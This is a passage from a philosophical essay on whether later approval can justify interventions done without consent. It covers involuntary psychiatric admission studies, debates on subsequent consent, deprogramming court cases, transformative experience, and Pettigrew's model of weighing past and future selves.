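In his directive, Felix gave his doctors permission in advance to override him. Most people admitted to psychiatric hospital against their will have left no such instruction, so anyone who wants to justify the admission by the patient's own wishes has to look at what she says afterward. Suppose Greta, who is psychotic, thinks her neighbours are poisoning her food and has almost stopped eating. She refuses to go to hospital, but her doctors admit her and give her antipsychotic medication. Two months later, she says they were right.

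Philosophers call this subsequent consent, meaning consent given to something after it has happened. Anna gave her captor something similar when she asked for more heroin. If Greta's answer helps to justify what her doctors did, it must differ from Anna's request in some way that doesn't depend on most people's higher opinion of psychiatrists than of kidnappers.

### The "thank you" theory

In the 1970s many American laws allowed compulsory admission only if a doctor judged the patient dangerous. The psychiatrist Alan Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger to others, and feared that such laws would make hospitals release the people they could treat and keep those they could not. In 1975 he proposed what he called the "thank you" theory. As Peele (1976) explains in *Mental Health and Law*, a review of Stone's book, the test is whether a former patient, once rational again, would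 thank the people who had locked her up and treated her. Stone thought patients would have reason to thank them only if the treatment worked, so he wanted doctors to review one another's results.

According to another reviewer, Robitscher, Stone's test was whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal, and a decent institution. Despite its name, the justification does not depend on Greta's actual thanks, and her admission could pass the test even if she stayed angry about it for the rest of her life. Gratitude from her and other patients would only help show whether psychiatrists were right about what a reasonable person would accept.

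### How many patients later approve

For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients, 140 of whom had come involuntarily, within two days of their arrival at two American hospitals. They interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Among those with usable answers, 64 had said on arrival that they did not need to be in hospital, and 33 of these (52%) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said that they needed to be there, only 9 (5%) now said that they had not.

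This result supports Stone less than it seems to, because many of the 64 had objected but entered voluntarily anyway. Among those the hospitals had committed against their will, 61% still thought they had not needed to be there, so a doctor who expected such a patient to agree later would be wrong more often than right.

In the largest study, *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (2010), Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55% of the 1,809 patients they could still interview gave a rating above 5, and after three months 63% of 1,613 did. At three months, 24% chose 10 and 13% chose 0.

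The missing patients could change this result considerably. About 1,016 people (63% of 1,613) approved, so the true figure for everyone recruited could be as low as 44%, if all the patients who dropped out disapproved, or as high as 74%, if they all approved. The researchers had also interviewed only half of the eligible patients at the start, and including the other half widens the possible range to between 22% and 87%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, because the patients who dropped out resembled the others in age, sex and diagnosis. However, people who are furious with a hospital may well avoid its researchers.

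Approval at three months also varied between countries, from 46% in England to 86% in Slovakia. Differences in diagnosis and severity of symptoms did not explain the gap. Priebe and colleagues suggest that laws that protect patients better may lead to more approval, but they found this pattern only after seeing the results, and it left much of the variation unexplained. Patients in different countries may also use rating scales differently.

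Owen, David and colleagues (2009), in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, asked a question closer to Stone's. From 350 consecutive admissions to an urban hospital, they identified patients who lacked decision-making capacity on arrival. A month later they tested capacity again and asked the patients what they thought of the decisions others had made for them. PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* reports that patients who had regained capacity were likely to approve, and that those who had not were much less likely to. One would expect this if approval came from recovered judgment. But assessors judge capacity partly by whether a patient appreciates that she is ill, and a patient who accepts this is more likely to approve of treatment, so capacity and approval are not entirely separate measures.

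| | Whom the researchers asked | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardner and colleagues | 64 patients who had denied needing hospital | A few weeks after discharge | 52% now said they had needed it |
| Priebe and colleagues | 1,613 involuntary patients | Three months after admission | 63% thought admission more right than wrong |
| Owen and colleagues | Patients who had lacked capacity | One month after admission | Approval more likely if capacity had returned |

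Newer studies are mixed. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a 2016 analysis from the same European project as Priebe's, found that 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission at three months, compared with 64.6% of the rest. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023) reports that two-thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed admission, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, none of whom thought their whole stay had been necessary. Those who had improved credited friendly staff and other patients. Nine people are too few to establish a rate,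 and Priebe and colleagues had already found that patients with schizophrenia approve less often than others.

### What the approval is worth

Treatment might have made patients more agreeable in general, which could explain these figures. Gardner and colleagues tested this. More agreeable patients should have viewed everything about their admission more favourably, but these patients changed their minds only about needing hospital. They reported as much coercion and unfairness as before. Such selective approval deserves more weight than Clara's approval of her opioid would if she had never found fault with it.

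The forced medication result also counts a little against the idea that drugs produce the approval, since patients who were medicated against their will approved less often. However, doctors probably forced medication on the patients who objected most, and these patients may have been less likely to approve of any treatment they were given.

Hospitals can produce agreement without any drug. A patient soon learns that she is more likely to go home if she says that she was ill and needed help. Suppose that Greta's admission was as likely as not to be good for her, and that a recovered patient who feels free to speak approves 80% of the time if her admission was good for her and 25% of the time if it was bad. Her approval then raises the probability that it was good to

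0.8 / (0.8 + 0.25) ≈ 76%.

If pressure on the ward raises these rates to 95% and 80%, her approval raises the probability only to 54%. Disapproval would lower it to about 20% in either case, so a patient who objects despite the pressure should be taken seriously. Gardner and colleagues reduced this pressure by interviewing patients after they had gone home and telling them that the interviewer was not part of the clinical staff. In the 2016 analysis, 11% of those interviewed were still in hospital.

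Greta may also approve of only part of what happened. Katsakou and others interviewed patients with mixed views. These patients believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. A patient who gives a rating above 5 may therefore believe that force was necessary, or only that some kind of help was.

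The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, concludes that if enough patients later approve of their treatment, this may show that doctors were reasonable to give little weight to patients' refusals, but it does not cancel those refusals. This treats approval as evidence about a policy. It doesn't mean that Greta gave her doctors permission, and it gives no reason to think that the policy was right for the patients who never approved.

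### A wager on the future

Some philosophers have given later consent more weight. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about advance directives) described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see that they were wise. He called this later recognition "future-oriented consent" and meant it as a limit on what parents may do.

For adults he relied mostly on a different idea, that rational people would accept some interference as a kind of insurance policy because they know they are sometimes ignorant, frightened or weak-willed. They would especially want protection from dangerous decisions they could not reverse, such as taking an addictive drug. He admitted that this might not justify much interference, since even heroin might not seriously disrupt a person's plans if it were cheap and easy to get. He also warned that an argument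 about what rational people would accept can really be a disagreement about values.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the suggestion about children into a theory that applies to everyone and rests on actual consent. Under this theory, a person has a right not to be interfered with, but she can give it up. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the central conditions: either she explicitly consents before the interference, or afterward she explicitly consents or is disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. So Greta need not say anything if she would agree after reading the notes her doctors made when she arrived. This view is attractive because the justification comes from her and not from her doctors' opinion of what is good for her.

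Van De Veer objected that a person who has a right keeps it until she gives it up. If Greta gave hers up in June, she still had it in April, when her doctors overrode it. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could change this. He added that if later consent justifies an admission, Greta's could be wrong only because lightning or a car killed her before she consented.

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, makes the same point about Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he eats his vegetables. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to appreciate the rule, nobody would conclude that his father should have given him the ice cream. Husak thinks Billy's later opinion is irrelevant even if his father could predict it perfectly. The father is justified if his decision is reasonable when he makes it, which depends on such things as how severe the restriction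 is, how likely it is to work, and how poorly equipped the child is to decide for himself.

Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens if the person changes her mind again. Greta might approve in June, regret the admission in September and approve again in December. It would be absurd if the morality of what her doctors did in April changed each time.

### Chwang's defence

By 2009 most philosophers had given up on the idea that subsequent consent can make an act permissible. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tried to revive it by arguing that every serious objection to it applies equally to consent given beforehand. If so, the objections must be mistaken, since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible.

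Chwang answers the objection that a patient may die before consenting by distinguishing what actually happens from what the person acting can reasonably expect. If whether an act was right depends on what actually happens, bad luck can also undermine a justification based on prior consent. For example, a patient might refuse an operation, and a malicious third party might convince the surgeon that she had agreed. If it depends on reasonable expectations, that surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did a doctor who had excellent grounds to expect consent from a patient who then died. Chwang says that critics judge prior consent by reasonable expectations and later consent by what actually happens.

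This also gives him an answer to Van De Veer's mystery. A bank can lend a person money today because she will repay it next year, and nobody thinks this requires anything to travel backward in time. But on the reading that relies on expectations, as Chwang accepts, the doctor's authority comes from the justified expectation of consent, not from the consent itself. The follow-up studies therefore matter, because if only 39% of committed patients who object come to agree that they needed hospital, a doctor usually can't justifiably expect later consent unless she knows something special about the patient.

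Chwang's comparison also leaves out part of the point of consent, which is to give people control over what others do to them. The deceived surgeon at least believes that his patient has exercised that control. Greta's doctor knows that she has said no, and acts on a forecast that she will change her mind. Even if the forecast is accurate, the doctor has made the decision for her. The argument is stronger when the person cannot exercise control at the time. The stranger who seizes Mill's traveller at the damaged bridge has no time to ask, and can be almost sure that the traveller will not mind. Chwang also has in mind research in emergency medicine, where patients often cannot answer and nobody is overriding a refusal.

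Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an intervention, and that their latest decision need not count most. A person may refuse while sober, then agree while drunk just before the intervention. Joel Feinberg suggested relying on the most voluntary decision, but Chwang is not satisfied with that either. He imagines a creature that is confused for its whole life except for five lucid minutes, when it decides that its beloved red hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It is not obvious that they should obey for the rest of its life.

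### Consent and gratitude

Kasachkoff and Van De Veer both assumed that subsequent consent is a form of gratitude. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a man out and so prevents him from boarding a plane that later explodes. The man may be delighted that they did it, but they still had no right to hit him.

Chwang agrees about the gang and argues that consent is different from gratitude. If a prankster throws Chwang's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, Chwang can be glad that the prankster threw it and still demand payment for his ruined belongings. He can also consent without being grateful. He once told a student who had cited his draft without asking that he did not mind, although he had no wish for the student to cite it. On his view, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to complain or seek compensation.

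This fits the patients in Gardner's study. Some had concluded that they needed to be in hospital, but the coerced patients showed little sign of gratitude and still felt coerced. It also means that the surveys do not measure consent in Chwang's sense. A patient can think that her admission was right and still want to sue over how the staff treated her.

But giving up a complaint probably does not make the original act permissible. Chwang tentatively suggests that subsequent consent may be forgiveness. People forgive others for wronging them, so if Greta forgives her doctors, she presumably thinks they did wrong, whereas if she had consented beforehand, she would have nothing to forgive. She may consider the matter closed without thinking that the doctors were entitled to act as they did.

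Rape is the hardest case for Chwang. A man who has sex with a woman against her will commits rape, even if he correctly predicts that she will not mind later. Chwang replies that it would equally be rape if she had consented the day before and refused at the time, and nobody thinks this discredits prior consent. He thinks sex has a special rule under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time. He also says that the man arguably did nothing wrong if the woman never welcomed the sex but later did not mind it. This claim is a strong reason to reject his account of consent. The special rule creates another difficulty. If it exists because sex is so intimate, it may also cover locking a person up and injecting her with drugs that change how she thinks. A refusal of compulsory treatment would then usually outweigh later consent to it.

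### When the intervention produces the approval

The most serious objection to relying on later consent is that the intervention may itself create that consent. If later consent were enough, a scientist could justify anything he did to people by brainwashing them into accepting it.

Chwang treats part of this as a problem about changes of mind. If the victim had an opinion before the brainwashing, that opinion surely counts for more than her later one. This seems right about Anna, who refused on the first day, before the heroin had affected her. But Greta's earlier opinion came from psychosis, and she expressed it while starving herself for fear of poison. Unlike Anna, she had better judgment after the intervention than before it. To avoid circularity, an observer needs some sign of Greta's recovery other than her approval, such as eating normally again and explaining why she no longer suspects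 the neighbours.

Some victims have no earlier opinion, like the child in Chwang's example who grows up in a cult and accepts its restrictions because her parents also taught her the values that justify them. Ordinary parents do something similar, and few people think their children's later approval is therefore worthless. Chwang says the difference is how the approval comes about. Brainwashing "short-circuits" the mind by skipping the person's reasoning, while the man whom a stranger drags off the bridge uses his reason to decide whether he minds. But prior consent produced by brainwashing does not count either, so Chwang concludes that the problem is not specific to later consent. He leaves it to others to say which ways of producing consent are legitimate.

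Greta's case shows that this gap is large. Her medication acted directly on her brain and gave her no reasons. If that alone meant it had bypassed her reasoning, her approval would be no better than Anna's. But the weight of an approval depends on how the drug led to it, not on whether a drug was involved. It seems that the medication restored Greta's ability to reason and that she then reached her own conclusion, whereas heroin gave Anna the conclusion directly.

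One could test this by asking whether Greta's opinion would respond to new evidence, as Clara's would to the news about her heart. If Greta learned after her discharge that a neighbour really had been poisoning her, and she still thanked her doctors, her gratitude would probably come from something other than reasoning. Gardner's patients did fairly well on a rough version of this test, because they kept criticising what they had always criticised. But a person's approval could also pass the test if someone had implanted new values in them and left their reasoning intact, as Sally's psychologists did.

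In a 2004 article that Chwang describes as offering a brief defence of subsequent consent, John Davis gives another reason why timing might not matter. He argues that respecting a person's autonomy does not always mean respecting a preference she has now. People can respect a wish long before or after someone has it, just as they can celebrate an event long after it happened. A person with two conflicting preferences may also have a third about which should prevail. A patient who is losing competence may have that third preference early on, which supports following her advance directive, while a patient who is regaining competence may form it only later. On his view, if Greta, once well, wants her approval to prevail over her earlier refusal, her doctors respected her autonomy by acting on a wish she did not yet have.

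The third preference needs the same scrutiny as the others, because Anna's captor could use the stronger drug to make her want her later wishes to prevail. Davis's distinction between rising and falling competence explains why that preference should not count, since there was nothing wrong with Anna's judgment that the drug could have repaired. The distinction does not explain what to do when people disagree about whether someone's competence is rising or falling.

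### Peterson v. Sorlien

The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a case of this kind in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). Susan Jungclaus Peterson, a 21-year-old student, had joined a religious group called The Way and sold her car to help pay her contributions to it. Her marks fell, she grew pale and irritable, and her parents became convinced that the group controlled her mind.

On 24 May 1976 her father picked her up from college and, instead of taking her home, drove her to a stranger's house in Minneapolis. A self-styled deprogrammer, someone who tries to argue members out of such groups, was waiting there with several helpers. According to Justice Wahl, who dissented, undisputed evidence showed that her father took her "kicking and screaming" to a basement bedroom and that she begged people to let her go. For two days she mostly lay curled up with her fingers in her ears. By Wednesday she was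 friendly and talkative. Over the following days she went roller-skating, played softball in a park, and flew to Ohio for a week with a former member of the group. She walked about alone there, and an FBI agent interviewed her to make sure she was safe.

When she returned on 9 June, her parents asked her to sign an agreement not to hold them liable for what they had done. She refused, went outside, waved down a police car and rejoined her fiancé at The Way. She then sued, and the jury found two of the deprogrammers liable for causing her emotional distress but rejected her claim of false imprisonment.

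The court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that the group's methods might have impaired her ability to consent, and that after three days she had become "like her old self". It treated her later affirmation of the defendants' actions as decisive. It held that parents or their agents are not liable for false imprisonment if they reasonably believe that they are rescuing an adult child with impaired judgment from a cult, and if the child "at some juncture assents". Because the court was reviewing a jury's verdict, it had to view the evidence in the way most favourable to the defendants, so its account of mind control was not an independent finding that The Way had brainwashed anyone.

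The trouble is that both sides could explain away whatever Susan did.

| Period | What Susan did | How an opponent could discount it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 24 May | Gave The Way her time and money | The group had worn down her judgment |
| First three days | Wept, screamed and asked to leave | The group still had a hold on her |
| Next 13 days | Stayed without complaint | Her captors had worn down her resistance |
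| After 9 June | Rejoined The Way and sued | The group had regained its hold |

The court accepted her behaviour in the third row and discounted the rest. This had some independent support, because she had many chances to leave in Ohio. She was also hearing both sides, since her fiancé telephoned every day to play her the group's tapes and beg her to come back. But if the deprogramming had restored her judgment, she presumably still had it when she waved down the police car. The court's reasoning depended on her being competent when she stayed, and it gave no good reason to think she was less competent when she left.

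Staying also did not mean that Susan accepted what had happened before. She may have been happy to play softball on Sunday and still have resented her time in the basement. Justice Wahl objected that the majority treated her later behaviour as consent to the first three days, and cited a Michigan kidnapping case in which the court had refused to do this. Chwang equates consent with giving up the right to complain. By that definition Susan never consented, because she refused when her parents asked her to give up that right.

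Justice Otis objected that the rule had no standard for impaired judgment beyond enthusiasm for an unorthodox belief. He added that a captive may "assent" because she is exhausted, and perhaps only until she recovers her composure. Under such a rule, deprogrammers would have a reason to continue until they got some sign of agreement, because it would protect them from liability.

### One abduction and two verdicts

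In a later case, *Eilers v. Coy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 1984), two people abducted together reacted differently. Relatives and hired deprogrammers seized Bill Eilers and his pregnant wife Sandy outside a clinic in 1982. The couple belonged to a strict religious group. The deprogrammers handcuffed Bill to a bed for at least two days in a room with boarded-up windows. After several days he began to cooperate, though he testified that he was pretending. On the sixth day, while they were moving him to another state, he jumped out of the car and shouted for help.

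The judge ruled that his apparent consent was no defence, because many captives would pretend to agree out of fear or to get a chance to escape. Unlike Susan, he had never been free to leave. His relatives had also decided beforehand to hold him for a week whether or not he consented, so his consent could hardly have been their justification.

Sandy stayed with the deprogrammers, left the group and divorced Bill. If later approval decides whether an act was permissible, the people who seized them both at the same moment may have wronged Bill but not Sandy. That is hard to believe, because they had no more permission from her than from him when they acted. It is much easier to believe that the abduction turned out better for her, but even this is uncertain because the deprogrammers had influenced her opinion of it.

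Former members have also accused a church of manipulation. In a case before the California Supreme Court, strangers had abducted and deprogrammed two church members, who then sued the church, alleging that its members had tricked them into joining. The church sued in turn over the deprogramming. A judge can investigate whether recruiters lied without deciding whether the recruits' present opinions are really their own, just as the judge in Bill's case could ask whether the doors were guarded.

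In Bill's case the judge also listed what the family could have done instead, such as calling the police or asking the courts for compulsory treatment. They had approached the authorities three weeks earlier, and a social worker had found that Bill was no danger to himself or others. In Susan's case the Minnesota Supreme Court had mentioned temporary guardianship, which lets a court send a member of such a group for treatment and leaves them free to return when it ends. These procedures require the family to make its case beforehand to someone with no stake in the answer, instead of taking a person away and then relying on what they can get that person to say.

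## Paul's vampires: choosing an experience that changes what one wants

Others tried to change Susan's and Bill's minds without asking them, but Hugo can refuse his single chance to become a vampire. The case comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In the version she tells on Oxford University Press's blog, vampires drink the blood of humanely farmed animals, avoid sunlight and sleep in coffins. All of Hugo's friends, whose interests and lives were much like his, have already become vampires, and all of them love it. "I'd never go back, even if I could," they tell him, but they can't explain why to a human. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul adds immortality, great strength and new senses to the attractions.

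An experience can be transformative in two ways. It is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting durian fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes what the person values. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks becoming a parent may be too.

Hugo's consent to the bite raises few problems, because he can give it beforehand, while his values are still his own. He does not know what being a vampire is like, but if valid consent required that kind of knowledge, nobody could consent to a first amputation. It is harder to say whether he has a good reason to agree.

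### What the friends' testimony is worth

Unlike Hugo, his friends know what it is like to be a vampire, and they have no obvious motive to mislead him. But the bite changed what they value, so they might praise their new lives whether or not the change was good for them.

Suppose Hugo thinks it as likely as not that a vampire's life would be good for him. If it would be, he expects all his friends to praise it. If it would not, he thinks there is a 70% chance that the bite makes every vampire love being one anyway, and a 30% chance that some of his friends would complain. Their unanimous praise then raises the probability that the life is good to

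0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59%.

Hearing from a thousand more delighted vampires would hardly raise Hugo's confidence further that becoming one would be good for him. He is unsure how the bite affects a person's judgment, and it affects everyone's in the same way. If it makes one friend's report unreliable, it makes the others' unreliable too.

Hugo would learn much more from a vampire who wanted to be human again or, as with Clara, from some complaints about the coffins. He could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the vampires' praise, such as whether they are still curious and still kind to their relatives. He can't try both conditions before choosing, as the Dutch patient did, because becoming a vampire is irreversible.

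### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's main worry would remain even if the friends' judgment were sound. Someone who has tasted chocolate and strawberry ice cream can imagine eating each and decide how much she values it. Hugo cannot imagine being a vampire, so he cannot assign a value to it in this way.

Paul's solution is to change the question, a proposal that Pettigrew (2018) sets out and criticises in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Someone offered durian should ask whether she wants to discover how it tastes, and should value the discovery whether or not the taste is pleasant. Hugo should likewise ask whether he wants to find out what a vampire's life is like, whatever it is like.

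Pettigrew objects that Paul's answer leaves the options unchanged, since the only way to discover the taste of durian is to eat it. The chooser now just ignores everything except the value of the discovery. If Hugo cannot tell what being a vampire would feel like, he has a reason to leave that feeling out of his decision, but no reason to leave out morality or his long-term plans. Paul's answer also seems to give anyone with enough curiosity the same reason to take heroin as Alice, who made herself addicted in order to experience addiction directly.

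Pettigrew, like several other philosophers, would rather treat the value of the unfamiliar life as one more thing to be uncertain about. In his deliberately simple example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. Someone who has no better evidence about himself can use these figures as his own probabilities:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

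If staying childless is worth 0 to him, he does slightly better by not adopting. He has decided without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul replies that someone who chooses like this is alienated from the decision and has let "Big Data or Big Morality" settle his future. Pettigrew answers that other parents' experience is evidence about how the chooser would value being a parent, so he is still acting on his own values. Sarah Moss objects instead that statistics of this kind do not amount to knowledge, and that rational decisions must rest on knowledge. Pettigrew thinks justified probabilities are enough.

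Elizabeth Harman also defends relying on testimony, in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015). She considers the worry that parents will report how glad they are that their children exist, without noticing that they could reasonably be glad even if having children had made their own lives worse. She accepts that this can make testimony unreliable but thinks people may still, in general, rely on what others say about the value of their lives.

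All this helps Hugo with an experience he cannot imagine, but not with one that changes his values. If every vampire is delighted, he can be fairly confident that he would be too, but he still has to decide whether delight caused by the bite is a reason to be bitten.

### Being glad afterward

People often choose to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) begins with an ordinary choice between working on her paper tonight and going to a film. She reasons that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. This seems to be good reasoning.

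A fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that she did. But she should wait, because she would be a better mother later and her own life would go much better.

Harman thinks it is entirely reasonable for the young mother not to wish that she had waited, because then her child would not exist. The mother can hold this preference without being confused about anything, and she can admit that things would have been much better if she had waited and had a different child. Harman sets aside cases where the girl's future gladness would be a distortion, such as a drug that would lead her to make disastrous choices and be happy with them.

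The mistake is to carry the preference back to an earlier time. Harman formulates a principle that would allow this. If a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and does not expect to be a worse judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true whenever a person holds them. But preferences also depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. Before she conceives, the girl has no child to be attached to, so it is not yet reasonable for her to prefer having that child to giving a later child a better start.

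Harman will be glad she worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is evidence that it was. But love would make the mother glad whether or not she had chosen well, and if she waited until her twenties, she would be just as glad about the child she had then. Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice would not show which is better either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would then find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. If she stops at four, she will be only mildly glad to have been prudent.

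So later approval can fail as evidence without being corrupt. When a captor's heroin makes Anna approve, her approval is corrupt, and a friend might hope that she will come to see this. It would be cruel to hope that the mother will one day regret having her child, because her approval is not corrupt. Even someone who thinks she should have waited has no reason to tell her that she is wrong to be glad.

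Harman applies this to parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, deafness will shape who he becomes, and they and Stevie may later be glad of the decision. Unlike those who dismiss deaf people's contentment as sour grapes, Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable, but she does not think it is an argument against the implant. She also makes the more controversial claim that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but her objection to the argument from gladness does not depend on it.

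People also become attached to their own characters. Harman likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being called lazy. If she joined the Army Reserves, she would become tougher and more respectful, and would come to value the change, but she denies that this gives her a reason to enlist. Similarly, Hugo's friends may see their lives clearly and be right to cherish what they have become, yet still have given him no reason to join them. He can turn them down without thinking that the bite has damaged their minds.

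Harman leaves open whether reasoning from later gladness becomes safe when a person would be glad of one choice and would regret the other, because there might be reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments. For Harman, later gladness is at most a sign that a choice was right. She notes that a desire theorist would also count the satisfaction itself in the choice's favor.

### Prudence when preferences depend on the choice

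The desire theorist then needs to know which desires to use. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers a man who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single, so whichever he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other.

Suppose a man would rate marriage 4 and single life 6 if he were married, but marriage 1 and single life −3 if he were single. His preferences as a husband imply that single life is better for him, but his desires in each life imply that marriage is good for him and single life is bad. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns of this kind of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us.

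Bykvist's solution is to disregard how a person would have felt about a life he never led. This excludes the husband's 6 for single life and the bachelor's 1 for marriage. The remaining scores are 4 for marriage and −3 for single life, so the man should marry, even though he will wish he hadn't. The philosopher Marina Moreno disputes Bykvist's approach to attitudes that change over a lifetime, arguing that well-being at a time is not a single concept and that it covers several separate questions.

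If we compare lives by how the person living each one would rate it, we can make sense of the marriage case. But, like Parfit's rule for the party and *King Lear*, this method favours any bite or drug that makes a person pleased enough with the result.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew gives weight to the person's present values too. He had been trying for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, and had watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their children more. On his view, a person is something like a company whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the current chief executive and has to decide on behalf of them all.

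To do this, the present self chooses the option with the highest value of

V(option) = Σ P(s | option) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

Here s is one way things could turn out, including what the person will value at each time, and the sum runs over all such ways. P(s | option) is how likely the present self thinks s is if he chooses the option. Uᵢ(s) is how highly his self at time i values what happens in s, and αᵢ is the weight given to that self. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from one outcome to another. The formula requires that different selves' values can be measured on a common scale, an assumption Pettigrew defends at length.

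Like Bykvist, Pettigrew leaves out what a self thinks of outcomes that do not happen. He therefore rejects all reasoning from future gladness, even about an evening's plans, because it relies on how the later self compares what happened with what did not. He imagines one pill that makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and another that makes the person hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. The person can order either the first pill followed by the sorbet or the second pill followed by the ice cream. Either order will leave the person preferring chocolate to lemon, so reasoning from future gladness favors the ice cream. But the person should obviously order the sorbet, because they will love it and would hate the ice cream.

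Suppose someone offers Hugo a pill that will make him crave, every morning, to count the tiles on his bathroom wall. The counting will take two minutes and delight him, but he will care somewhat less about his work and his friends. His past and present selves rate this life at 2, and his future self would rate it at 18. If he declines, all three selves will rate his life at 6. The value of taking the pill is 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w, where w is the weight given to his future self.

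| Weight of the future self | Value of taking the pill | Value of declining | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 3.6 | 6 | Decline |
| 1/4 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 1/3 (equal weights) | 7.3 | 6 | Take the pill |
| 3/5 | 11.6 | 6 | Take the pill |

The verdict depends entirely on w, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly limits it. Even a low fixed weight does not rule out every such pill. If w is 1/10, taking the pill still comes out as the better choice if it is strong enough to make the future self rate the tile-counting life above 42.

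### Looking for weights that exclude the craving

Pettigrew recognizes that equal weights make it too easy to give up one's values. In an oppressive society, they could imply that a person should learn to love the oppression rather than fight it. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values, at least about the outcomes at stake.

For example, the future self's weight could be 1 / (1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between how the future and present selves rate the life in question. For the pill, the gap is 16, so the weight is 1/17 and the pill is worth about 2.9. This weighting excludes the craving at any strength, because a stronger craving would widen the gap and shrink the weight, keeping the pill's worth below 3.

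Pettigrew has since used his account to assess nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed their values. Pettigrew's weighted average lets their earlier values count against that approval.

But suppose Hugo is also thinking of adopting a child. He is reluctant, because he loves quiet evenings and long dinners with his friends, and he rates life as a father at 2. He expects that once he loved the child, he would rate it at 18. These are the same numbers as before, so any weighting based only on the numbers must give the same answer about adopting as about taking the pill. Hugo should do both under equal weights and neither under closeness. Closeness allows parenthood for people who already want children, but it would also allow the pill for someone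 who already rather liked the idea of counting tiles.

Pettigrew also gives a self more weight if it shares more memories and beliefs with the present self. This favours the pill, which changes little except what Hugo cares about, over ten years of fatherhood, which would change nearly everything. A past self also gets more weight if it made sacrifices from which the person now benefits. A woman who spent years training as a musician and now prefers physics may owe something to the self who practised. This could tip Hugo towards adoption if he once saved for a family home, but not if he never wanted children until he had one.

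Hugo could instead give no weight to values he acquired in a way that bypassed his judgment. The pill certainly bypasses it, but falling in love with a baby largely does too. Mele's account also makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, as Hugo would by taking the pill on purpose.

A more promising idea is to give more weight to a future self whose enthusiasm would depend more on how its life went. Some parents find that they dislike being parents and say so, even though they love their children. Hugo would adore his tiles however badly the rest of his life went. This test separates a typical parent from Hugo, but it does so by measuring how far the later self's rating is evidence of a good life. It therefore gives up the idea that satisfying a desire improves a life simply because the person has that desire. It would also give little weight to the part of a parent's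 gladness that comes from attachment to the actual child, because that part is the least likely to change with how things go.

The simplest explanation of the difference is that a child is worth loving and a tiled wall is not worth counting. Weights based on that would exclude the craving and keep parenthood, but they would require a view about what is worth wanting, as an objective-list theory does, and Pettigrew set out to avoid relying on such a view. He does consider giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a love of oppression, but this wouldn't exclude the desire to count tiles, which is pointless rather than wrong.

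### Trying to acquire a value

Each of Hugo's choices so far has seemed to replace one set of values with another all at once. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually, by working at it. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation course because she wants to love music she does not yet enjoy. The student can't fully explain her reason for taking the course, because she would already have to appreciate the music to see it. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person grasps only in part.

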